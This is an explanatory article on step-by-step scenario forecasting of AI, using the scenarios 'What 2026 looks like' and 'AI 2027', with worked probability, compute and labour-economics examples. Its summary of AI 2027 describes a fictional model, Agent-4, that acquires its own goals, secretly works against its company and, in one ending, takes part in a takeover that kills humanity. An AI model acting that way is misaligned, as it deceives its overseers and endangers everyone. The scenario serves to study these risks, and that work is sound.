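# Incremental conditional forecasting: projecting AI capabilities and their effects one step at a time

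## What is incremental conditional forecasting, and where did it come from?

Incremental conditional forecasting is a way of predicting how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop and affect the world, one step at a time. The forecaster starts from what AI systems can do now and describes what the next year will probably look like. The forecaster then assumes that this description came true and uses it to predict the following year. Steps can be shorter than a year, and each covers more than technology. If a new system can do the work of a junior programmer, the forecaster also has to predict what firms do about hiring and how voters and officials react, because the next step starts from those outcomes.

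Incremental conditional forecasting produces a scenario, which is a detailed, dated account of one possible future. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the first of the two best-known scenarios and co-wrote the second. *What 2026 looks like* (2021) runs from 2022 to 2026. *AI 2027* (2025), which he wrote with Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, begins in mid-2025 and reaches AI far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. People who write scenarios mostly call the method "scenario forecasting", as Kokotajlo and the journalist Jasmine Sun do in the interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*.

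### The 2021 instruction

Kokotajlo described the method at the top of his 2021 post: write a history of 2022, condition on it, write a history of 2023, and repeat for later years. Conditioning on a history means treating it as having happened and asking what follows.

He added that the history should be as realistic as the writer can make it, meaning that the writer knows of no alternative that is equally detailed and clearly more plausible. He worked forwards because most storytellers, he wrote, choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future without anyone directing them towards a point.

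*What 2026 looks like* builds each year's forecast on the years before it, as its account of the computer chip supply shows. In the 2023 entry, companies train enormous models that take a year and a significant fraction of the output of chip designers such as Nvidia. In 2024 nobody trains anything substantially bigger, and the resulting chip shortage begins to ease because manufacturers have had time to build new factories. By 2025 the interesting work is in running models for longer before they answer. In 2026 AI assistants finally become useful for serious economic tasks, money pours in, and a new shortage begins despite the added factories, just when manufacturers thought they had caught up.

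The scenario also projects politics step by step. In the 2024 entry, governments, campaigns and platforms use language models to persuade people and to censor them. By the 2026 entry, the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. The politicians of many Western countries are products of that environment and can agree on very little.

### Conditional probability, state and branch

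The word "condition" comes from probability theory, and an everyday case shows what it means there. Suppose a commuter keeps a record of 100 winter mornings. Her bus came late on 30 of them, so on a morning about which she knows nothing, she should put the chance of a late bus at 30%. But it had snowed before 20 of those mornings, and on 16 of the 20 the bus was late. If she looks out of the window and sees snow, she should say 80%. That figure is the conditional probability of a late bus given snow:

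P(late | snow) = P(late and snow) / P(snow) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.80

On the 80 mornings without snow, the bus came late 14 times, or 17.5% of the time. The overall 30% averages snowy and snowless mornings, so it is a poor estimate for either. A conditional forecast is a forecast of one thing given that another has happened. In *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the forecasting company FutureSearch asks for two forecasts of the outcome, one assuming the condition holds and one assuming it does not.

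The commuter does not need to wait for the snow. She can suppose on Sunday that it will snow overnight, judge how likely a late bus is on that supposition, then suppose the late bus as well and judge whether she will miss her nine o'clock meeting. Probability theory has a rule for such a sequence, the chain rule:

P(snow, late bus and missed meeting) = P(snow) × P(late bus | snow) × P(missed meeting | snow and late bus)

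Each factor on the right corresponds to one step of the method. The rule holds for any series of events, even if the events depend on one another. Some forecasters work directly with these probabilities. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to draw up trees of linked forecasting questions about the risks of AI. These trees are a simplified form of Bayesian network. Scenario writers usually work in prose and follow a single path. The yearly entries in Kokotajlo's 2021 post, for example, give no probabilities for the events they describe.

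Each step starts from the state, which is everything about the world at the end of one period that matters for the next. For the commuter on Monday morning, the state is the snow on the road, however it got there. For AI, the state includes much more. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI* (2025), from the blog Forecasting AI Futures, sorts it into variables such as AI capabilities, computing power, security at the laboratories, regulation, geopolitics and public opinion, and traces how a change in one affects the others. Suppose someone leaks an advanced model from an American laboratory and criminals use it for large-scale fraud. The public angrily demands tighter security, the laboratories comply, and foreign governments then find the next model harder to steal.

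The mid-2026 section of *AI 2027* gives an example of a state in use. OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, has a model called Agent-1 that makes the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster. China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, and its best company is about six months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain is working to keep out top criminal gangs but has hardly begun to defend itself against a foreign government. Chinese intelligence agencies believe they could steal a model, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security.

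Conditioning on this state means taking it as settled, even if a reader doubts that China would ever end up with 12%. The writer of the next step asks only what the Chinese leadership would do with the opportunity. It could steal Agent-1 at once, or it could wait for a stronger model and risk facing tighter security. Each answer begins a branch, an alternative continuation from the same state. The scenario follows the second branch, in which China steals the successor, Agent-2, in February 2027. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI* treats a decision of this kind as a "crossroads", a detail with disproportionately large consequences. The length of the wait affects both the odds that the theft succeeds and how capable the stolen model is.

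A capability level is what AI systems can do at a given date, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Downstream effects are the changes in the economy, politics and society that follow from a capability and its use. In late 2026 of the same story, OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much, which is part of the capability level. The turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers and a protest by 10,000 people in Washington are downstream effects. The projection for January 2027 starts from a state that includes all of these.

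### From the vignette workshops to AI 2027

The method grew out of a writing exercise. AI Impacts, a small think tank that studies the future of AI, wanted concrete stories, which it called vignettes, to complement the abstract arguments common in the field. After a trial day earlier in the year, Katja Grace and Kokotajlo organised an online workshop for 25 and 26 June 2021. In *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, Kokotajlo (2021) proposed that participants write plausible histories of the future, criticise the implausible parts of one another's, revise, and repeat. One of his sample criticisms was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Participants did not need literary talent, and they could come just to criticise. According to AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), this cycle should continue until complaints about realism die down.

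Kokotajlo recalled in the interview with Sun that participants understood the task in two ways. Some wrote fiction about a day in a character's life in, say, 2035. Others, including Kokotajlo, started from the present and worked forward, giving dates as they went. This second approach became incremental conditional forecasting. Kokotajlo sees the difference as one of aim, since most fiction is written to entertain or prove a point, while he was trying to guess what would happen.

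He spent a couple of hours starting *What 2026 looks like* at the workshop and then, by his own rough estimate, two months of half-time work on it before posting it on 6 August 2021. He was working for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, at the time. He meant to continue the story until it reached a decisive end such as extinction or utopia, but it stops at 2026. He later explained in a comment under the post that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI systems taking over, which he found hard to write about, and that he wanted to publish the earlier years first. He never returned to the draft. He gave this explanation because he suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to be decades away had accepted the story without noticing where it was heading.

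Others took up the format. Eli Lifland's *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024) describes an event at which each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In groups of three, participants then made conditional forecasts from each other's scenarios, estimating when ASI would arrive if the world had followed the scenario up to a given stage. Lifland and Romeo Dean, who ran a variant of the workshop, later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, former AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen and blogger Scott Alexander. Kokotajlo had joined and left OpenAI since writing his first scenario. He estimated that the new one took five people more than half a year of full-time work. They drafted it period by period, as he had drafted the first.

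In the scenario of *AI 2027*, impressive but unreliable AI agents come on the market in 2025. During 2026 the company OpenBrain uses its own models to speed up its research, China gathers its chips into one enormous data centre, and AI begins to take some jobs. China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human, and by September it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and lets the company make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. Agent-4 has also acquired goals of its own and secretly works against the company. Researchers find suggestive evidence of this, and someone leaks their memo to the press in October. A committee of company leaders and officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while the Chinese project is two months behind. In the "race" ending they keep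 using it, and AI systems spread through the government and the armed forces, build a robot economy, and eventually kill all humans with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending they withdraw Agent-4, bring in outside researchers, switch to designs whose reasoning people can monitor, and build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee, which uses its power largely for the good of the world.

The authors first wrote the race ending, the continuation that seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending, which they thought was the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They do not recommend either. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board, but their median estimates were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added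 in November 2025.

Rodriguez and Cox say in their introduction to a 2026 podcast episode that millions of people read the scenario, including the American vice president, J. D. Vance. The team has since written others. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind it, while the original put the competition three to nine months back. This scenario follows a new path from a different state, whereas the original's race and slowdown endings branch from the same state. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the team instead describes what it thinks should happen.

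### The older scenario tradition and three neighbouring methods

Planners used the word "scenario" long before AI forecasters adopted it. Historians usually begin with Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation who later founded the Hudson Institute. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the 1967 book that Kahn wrote with Anthony Wiener as one of the most famous products of professional futurism. The research institute SRI helped turn the technique into a routine for business, and SRI's *Scenario planning* lists Royal Dutch Shell among the companies that used its approach. Hudson Institute's *The use of scenarios* already says that a scenario should start from a reasonable version of the present and that its decision-makers should behave believably. It also warns against keeping to the most probable events, a point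 on which Kokotajlo's aim differs. So many schools have since used the word that Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found scholars complaining of confusion over its meaning.

Three other ways of thinking about the future sit close to the step-by-step scenario.

A single-question forecast gives a probability for one event whose outcome can be checked later, such as a 20% chance that an AI system passes a particular test by December. A scenario combines dozens of events into one history, which its writer offers as a best guess without giving a probability for each event.

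Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it to future dates. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The curve projects a single quantity. A scenario writer can start from that projection, then work out how people would respond and whether their actions would change the trend.

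In scenario planning, people describe several contrasting futures and consider how a given strategy would fare in each. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on the work of the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends this approach as a complement to forecasting. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* gives policy-makers five scenarios, ranging from a new slump in AI to runaway progress. Kokotajlo and his co-authors, by contrast, began by looking for the one continuation they found most plausible.

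## How is such a forecast written, step by step?

A scenario writer goes through the same short routine for every period that the scenario covers:

1. Choose a starting date, establish what AI systems can do on that date, and decide how long each step will be.
2. List the state, including who leads and by how much.
3. Project capabilities to the end of the step, using measured trends and the plans that companies and governments already have.
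4. Go through the actors one at a time and ask how each would respond to the new capabilities and to one another.
5. Update the state.
6. Look for contradictions, both inside the step and with earlier ones, and go back to fix them.
7. Treat the result as settled and start the next step from it.

The right length for a step depends on how quickly the forecaster expects people to react to one another. Kokotajlo used whole years in 2021. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, uses steps of about four months until the end of 2026 and one month from January 2027. In that story, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and the American president orders cyberattacks in response. By September, OpenBrain has built two more generations of AI. A single entry for 2027 would have covered all of this at once, without the intermediate states needed to work out each response.

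The list describing the state of the world at each step can be short. The PDF edition of *AI 2027* starts each chapter with a small chart of it, and the website shows similar figures beside the text. For 2026 they include OpenBrain's revenue ($35 billion), its computing costs ($40 billion) and AI's share of American power capacity (2.5%). A writer who fills in the same figures at every step will notice if a company is spending money it has no way of raising.

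To project capabilities through 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 they projected faster progress, because AI systems in the story were by then doing much of the research. They trusted these later projections much less. In the story, AI overtakes humans at every task during 2027. That pace was roughly their median guess, but they thought the change could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

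A forecaster can also build a number from its parts. In the story, China's computing power doubles in the year to mid-2026, reaching the equivalent of 3 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a unit. Smuggling adds 450,000 of the extra 1.5 million, Huawei's chips add 800,000, and legal imports add 250,000. A reader who expects customs officers to stop half of the smuggling can subtract 225,000 from the total without changing the other figures.

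Writers often notice a contradiction only when they reach a later step. While drafting a scenario about what governments should do, the same team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. They realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. They went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop it.

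People can also try the whole process in an afternoon. In the interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo described exercises in which participants wrote scenarios for three hours, then taped them to a wall in order of how fast events moved and spent an hour reading them. Two writers could then look for the date at which their scenarios diverged. Lifland reported in *scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* that nearly all of the 23 people who returned a feedback form after the 2024 workshop thought it was a good use of their time, and that they generally got more from the writing than from the discussion. Dean later helped run a version in which participants also forecast scores on seven AI benchmarks, and the organisers concluded that about three would have been enough.

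### What happens next, and is the world in equilibrium?

Two questions help the writer predict how people will respond. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the same team at the AI Futures Project, adds a second question: "Is the world in equilibrium?"

Asking what happens next takes the writer past the first consequence that comes to mind. When Kokotajlo was writing his 2021 scenario, he supposed that many people would soon be talking to chatbots and asking about the chatbots' feelings and opinions. Companies might then train the chatbots to give dull, approved answers, and customers would complain and demand more personality. He said he would not have thought of any of this if he had not worked year by year.

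The world is in equilibrium if every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others have done and the limits it faces. Game theorists call much the same idea a Nash equilibrium. Suppose one of two bakeries on a commuter street starts opening at six and sells out by seven. A forecast in which the second bakery still opens at eight a year later is out of equilibrium, because the second owner has not made an obvious move. Either she will start opening earlier, or something prevents her, such as a shortage of staff, which the forecast should include. Such an unmade move is therefore a good candidate for what happens next.

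In a private scenario that he wrote while working at OpenAI, Kokotajlo found that if one company pulls ahead and its AI begins to speed up its own research, the companies a few months behind no longer gain from an unregulated race. They then have an incentive to raise safety concerns and call for regulation. In July 2027 of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals do this, but OpenBrain already has the president's support.

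However, governments do not always follow their interests. A reader commented under the team's post that the equilibrium test fails with a president like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls the reader thought came from ego or whim. The reader imagined Xi Jinping insulting Trump over AI on national television. The insult would not change either country's interests, but the reader was sure that American policy would shift massively. On this view, a forecaster should assume that a nation acts rationally only if it has consistently done so.

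In a footnote to the post, the team had already granted that actors may fail to serve their own interests because they cannot coordinate, lack information or overlook an option. In such cases, they said, the writer should state the reason. *AI 2027* does this for China, which in the story does not fully commit to AI until mid-2026 because the General Secretary prefers physical manufacturing and distrusts software companies.

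That answer works for a lasting quirk, which the writer can add to the state and apply at every later step. It is less useful for a whim, because nobody can predict which insult will change a policy. For an erratic leader, past behaviour is probably a better guide than national interest, and the writer may need a branch for each of the more likely reactions.

A writer can also make every step too quiet. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland asked his host to imagine a 3% chance each month of some very strange event. A writer who always chooses the likeliest outcome will leave the event out every month. But over 30 months, roughly the time from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is

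1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60

The uneventful story would then be right in most individual months but have only a 40% chance of being right throughout. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably contained too few strange events. He also saw why a writer might leave them out, since any particular one is unlikely and gives critics something to attack.

### One step in full: late 2025 to early 2026

In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain is building the world's biggest data centres in late 2025. It has spent $100 billion on them so far, and they hold the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. Its best public model is Agent-0. OpenBrain wants to automate as much of its own work as it can, so it has also trained an internal model, Agent-1, to be especially good at helping with AI research. Its rivals are three to nine months behind.

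The next step begins with capabilities. The authors forecast that Agent-1 will score 80% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, up from the 65% that they expected of the best agents in mid-2025. They also expect it to match top human experts who have eight hours for a well-defined piece of AI research engineering. A model like this makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster. The authors attribute about half of all AI progress to algorithms and the other half to increased computing power, so progress as a whole would be about 25% faster:

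0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25

The next step is to forecast how the companies respond. OpenBrain's rivals have been spending heavily on their own data centres, and several now offer models at least as good as Agent-0, including one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which makes commercial sense because customers now have little reason to pay for Agent-0.

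OpenBrain's executives also have a new reason to worry about theft. A year earlier, the worst a spy could do was leak the company's algorithmic secrets. If China now stole Agent-1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it could speed up its research by nearly 50%. The think tank RAND grades the security of AI companies on a five-level scale, and OpenBrain is still at level two, which protects it only from low-priority attacks by capable hackers. About 5% of its employees work on security, but the company mostly stops them from introducing measures that would slow research. The scenario thus explains why OpenBrain is exposed, as its footnote about equilibrium requires.

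| Part of the state | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | Where the new entry comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train the best public model | 10²⁷ operations (Agent-0) | 4 × 10²⁷ operations (Agent-1) | Trend |
| Score on OSWorld | 65% (forecast for mid-2025) | 80% | Trend |
| OpenBrain's data centres | 2.5 million H100 equivalents | Still growing, to at least double during 2026 | Trend and building plans |
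| OpenBrain's progress on algorithms | No figure | 1.5 times as fast as without AI | Trend, plus a judgement about how much AI helps researchers |
| Rivals | 3 to 9 months behind | Several match or beat Agent-0 | Incentives |
| Who can use Agent-1 | OpenBrain only | The public | Incentives |
| Main security worry | Leaked secrets (early 2025) | Theft of Agent-1's weights | Incentives |
| Name of the leading company | OpenBrain | OpenBrain | Made up for detail |
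| Releases by OpenBrain | Agent-0 | One new model after about eight months | Made up for detail |

AI 2027 labels few of its entries, so the last column relies partly on its footnotes and its general account of the method. The authors say they simplified the model releases. They expected a real company to release models more often than every eight months, but left out the smaller ones to keep the story short. For late 2026, they specify the type of contract under which the Pentagon hires OpenBrain, although they were "not at all confident" that it was the most likely type.

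Some invented details affect the forecast more than others. Renaming OpenBrain would change nothing. But AI 2027 also includes a single leading company with a lead of several months, and a closer race would alter the responses at this step and every later one.

A reader can also check the numbers for contradictions. In the story, the new data centres could train a model with 10²⁸ operations in 150 days. Spread over 2.5 million chips, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second, roughly a third of an H100's rated maximum, which is realistic for a large training run. The story also describes 10²⁸ operations as a thousand times the computation that went into GPT-4, but its own figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵, makes it 500 times. The difference affects nothing later in the story.

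By early 2026 in the forecast, one successful theft would speed up China's research considerably. Theft is therefore an obvious move for China, and the mid-2026 step starts from that point.

### How the team drafted AI 2027

Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined about six months later. The authors worked period by period to an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. According to the PDF edition, they did this "many times". Kokotajlo dates the draft that became *AI 2027* to December 2024.

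He supplied the overall vision and much of the main narrative, and he, Lifland and Larsen all worked on every part of the content. Dean wrote the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he took no credit for the forecast itself.

The team sent drafts to outside readers several times. In the biggest round, at the end of December 2024, more than 100 people commented, and the team spent the next couple of months working through their comments and building the website. The reviewers included dozens of specialists in AI governance and AI technology.

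The team had the most trouble with politics. An early draft had California passing SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI, but the bill failed, so they changed the story. They avoided forecasting the 2024 presidential election because it would be over before they published. For 2028, they asked think-tank staff and congressional aides in Washington what to expect. Kokotajlo recalled that nobody knew, so the team used its best guess, which was that Vance wins. Kokotajlo warned readers not to make much of this guess.

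### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise is a game in which people play companies and governments and move through a scenario turn by turn. Because a person decides how each actor responds, the writer does not have to imagine every response alone.

Researchers were running such games about AI well before *AI 2027*. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* describes one that has been in development since 2018. In the earliest version, participants played a wide range of powerful actors and could take any action they liked, and each turn represented two years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams now typically play governments and technology companies. The developers found that the companies usually end up in a race and stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader.

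About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told Sun that the authors wrote as far as the wilder events of 2027, then stopped to play several games before continuing. They considered turning one of the games directly into the scenario, but instead wrote their own story and borrowed ideas from what the players did.

In one game, somebody suggested using very advanced AI to build a reliable lie detector for humans. The authors had not thought of this, and it changed the rest of the game. The American and Chinese presidents had been negotiating a treaty, but each side's advisers doubted that the other would keep it. With a lie detector, each country could question the other's leaders every day about whether they knew of any violation, so a treaty became much more practical. The American president also used the device to test his own people's loyalty. Many failed, and the country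 went through a coup and a countercoup.

The team argues that these games produce stories roughly in equilibrium, because each player looks for moves that serve the goals of one role. Players may also lose their tempers or misread one another, which could supply some of the behaviour that the reader who brought up Trump found missing. But they can act only on what they know about the people they represent, so AI researchers might play a technology company well but the Chinese leadership badly.

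The AI Futures Project has since said it has run about 35 exercises. It also offers the game to other groups.

### The research supplements

The team published longer forecasts alongside the story to support claims that, according to the AI Futures Project, it could not fully justify in the main text. The forecasts cover computing power, timelines, AI goals, security and "takeoff", meaning how quickly AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence. Lifland said it was only partly true that the team made these forecasts first and then wrote a story to fit them.

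*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated how many AI chips the world would produce by looking at bottlenecks in the supply chain. The scenario team had done much of this work on computing power early enough to copy the results into the scenario, and they could adjust the numbers later without rewriting the plot. For example, in March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human thinking speed. The team got this figure by assuming that the company devotes 6% of its computing power to running the copies and that each copy needs about as much as a model with 10 trillion parameters would today.

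The authors also forecast the AI's goals before writing the corresponding part of the story. They did not know what an advanced AI would want, so they wrote out several hypotheses and used the one they found most likely. In the scenario, the AI comes to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and influence. Lifland recalled giving this hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

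The supplements on timelines and takeoff came later, when the dates in the story were largely settled and hard to change. Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Alexander said they kept 2027, which Kokotajlo still considered the most likely year, partly because "it would be annoying to change". Lifland said that shifting the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing between milestones, but otherwise the two supplements mainly explained the team's reasoning, so they are weak independent evidence for the story's dates.

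### Why the authors added a second ending

AI 2027 includes a slowdown ending to show what success might look like and which decisions would separate it from disaster. Another reason, Lifland told AXRP, was that with only the race ending, readers might have thought the team was more certain of catastrophe than it was.

Writing the new ending was harder than the team expected. In the published version, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, which happens to be long enough to make its AI safe. The team first tried to write a version in which humanity would still survive if the problem took much longer to solve. They worked on it for some time but could not make it realistic. China was only months behind, and they found no believable course of events in which the leading company could accept a long delay. Lifland considered the failed attempt valuable because it showed the team how much their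 good ending depended on luck.

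## How does one reason from a capability to its effects on the economy and society?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases a cheap version of Agent-1 in late 2026, and the job market for junior software engineers falls into turmoil. For the release to have that effect, firms have to buy the model, find that it works on their own code, reorganise their teams around it and decide they need fewer beginners. A firm could stop at any of these points, or it could use the cheaper code to take on more projects and hire more people.

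A forecaster who goes straight from "AI can write code" to "programmers lose their jobs" is making several forecasts at once, each conditional on the one before. Writing them out separately shows where the change could stall and what could be measured to find out whether it does.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), divides the path from a capability to its effects on society into three stages. *Capability existence* is the point at which a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* is the point at which that ability becomes part of widely used products or ways of working. *Societal transformation onset* is the point at which it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations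 between states. An AI researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and its human authors directed, checked and revised the text, catching invented references, misattributed quotations and overstated claims. Because the report summarises other people's research, its figures are worth checking where possible. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, cite the same survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues as the RAND report, and give the same median date, 2047, for AI that outperforms people at every task. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also repeat a result that the RAND report cites from the research organisation METR, that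 experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools.

Another RAND claim is less secure. The researchers in Grace's survey put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years after their date for AI that beats people at every task. The RAND summary says the date is later because full automation also requires deployment, but a later chapter of the same report uses the gap as an example of how a question's wording changes the answers. If wording explains most of the gap, the gap is weak evidence of how long deployment takes.

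The gap between adopting a technology and seeing its economic effects can be long. According to Sarma and colleagues, productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power. They contrast this with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months. The comparison is uneven because new user accounts are a sign of early deployment, whereas industry-wide productivity gains come in the last stage.

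### What slows each link

Cost and reliability are the first obstacles to deploying a capability. A laboratory can announce a capability as soon as a system has shown it, but a business needs the system to work nearly every time and to cost less than a worker. METR's best-known time horizons describe the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time. A firm that gave such tasks to an AI system would have to find the failures, which might take nearly as long as doing the work.

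Assumptions about this link can greatly change an economic forecast. Karger and colleagues review estimates of how much AI will add to the growth of total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Daron Acemoglu estimated about 0.07 percentage points a year, because he judged that most of the tasks exposed to AI are low in value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points, at least seven times as much, depending on adoption and on the share of tasks that firms could profitably automate.

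Regulation can delay or prevent the use of a system that is already cheap and reliable. A hospital may need official approval before it uses one, and its lawyers may ask who is liable for the system's mistakes. A developer may also choose to keep its best model to itself.

AI tools now spread quickly among programmers. A developer survey by JetBrains (2026), which sells programming tools, found that adoption of OpenAI's Codex rose from 3% in January 2026 to 16% in May–July. It also found that 31% of developers used Anthropic's Claude Code more than any other AI coding tool. But far more developers know about these tools than use them. By the summer, 65% had heard of Codex, while 79% knew of GitHub Copilot and 21% had adopted it.

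Adoption figures count users, and revenue, which *AI 2027* forecasts for OpenBrain, measures what customers pay. Neither measures how much more those customers produce, and the customers may not know themselves. Sarma and colleagues report that developers in METR's trial, who used AI tools from early 2025, believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

Once firms have deployed a system, its economic effects are slowed mainly by the need to change the work around it. Firms have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and reorganise departments, and they pay for all of this before they see any benefit. Economists call this a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity stalls or dips before it climbs. Physical supply also slows the effects, since robots, power plants and data centres take years to build. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected AI to use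 4.0% of American electricity in 2030, up from about 1% in 2024, or 7.4% if AI advanced very quickly.

A forecaster should look for evidence of the middle stage, because a fall in employment in occupations exposed to AI may have other causes. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard then found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly connected to which firms had adopted generative AI. If AI were the main cause, the decline should be largest at the firms that use it. Karger and colleagues, who summarise both studies, suggest that changes in demand, in how firms organise tasks or in the supply of workers may explain part of the decline.

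### From lines of code to software that people use

Software is a good industry for following the whole chain, because programmers leave a record of almost every stage of their work. Demirer and colleagues used data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Synchronous agents write and edit code while the developer watches. Asynchronous agents work alone on a whole task until they finish.

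The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. They avoided comparisons within the same year because many apparent non-adopters might be using AI privately.

Their headline measure was the number of commits, which are saved bundles of related changes. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. With synchronous agents as well, the increase was about 140%, and with all three generations it reached 180%. The gains were much smaller at the stages closer to the user:

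| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three generations (1 = no AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Developers were not randomly assigned to use the tools, so part of the increase may be due to people adopting the tools just as their workload was growing. The researchers tried to rule this out, for example by running the same test on coding tools that do not use AI. But earlier field experiments found a gain of about 26% from autocomplete, so the estimates for commits may be somewhat high.

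Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that each stage requires. Somebody has to review the code, decide whether it belongs in the product and prepare the release. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while people put the same effort into the next, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number θ measures how strongly each stage depends on the output of the one before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily that output can replace human effort. Extra code can largely make up for a shortage of reviewers if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1. The researchers estimated σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

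Suppose θ is 0.5. Doubling the amount of code then raises output at the next stage by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten, or even having an unlimited supply, raises output by only 26%. The reviewers are already as busy as they can be, but in practice developers could spend less time writing code and more time reviewing it, which would raise output further.

Released software still needs users. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, and measured how much people used them. The number has grown since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, mildly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months has not grown in any of the four, and a rising share fail to reach even a modest audience.

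The new applications may be poor, or people may take time to discover good ones. The data cannot show which explanation is right, but each leads to a different forecast. Better AI models could improve poor applications, but they would do less to help people discover good ones. The figures also leave out software that firms buy or write for their own use, where AI may be producing more value.

### What happens if a forecaster skips the middle

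Suppose two forecasters both know that AI tools raise the number of commits by 180%. One writes that the country's software output will nearly triple. The other first asks how many developers will use the tools and supposes the answer is 40%. She then applies the gain in releases, 30%, to that group. If adopters and non-adopters previously released equal amounts of software, total releases rise by

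0.40 × 30% = 12%

The first forecaster's 180% is fifteen times as large, and he builds the next step on this mistake. He may project a collapse in software prices, the failure of established software companies and a political movement of unemployed programmers. Each of these could follow sensibly from the wrong output figure. The 2021 scenario's failed forecast about propaganda may partly result from a similar jump from what language models could do to what they would achieve.

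Estimates for developers as a whole are also much smaller than 180%. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions in the work of about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI writes 29% of these functions in the United States. They put the resulting increase in quarterly code contributions at 3.6% in the description of their public dataset, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026). Presumably, AI wrote many functions that people would otherwise have written themselves.

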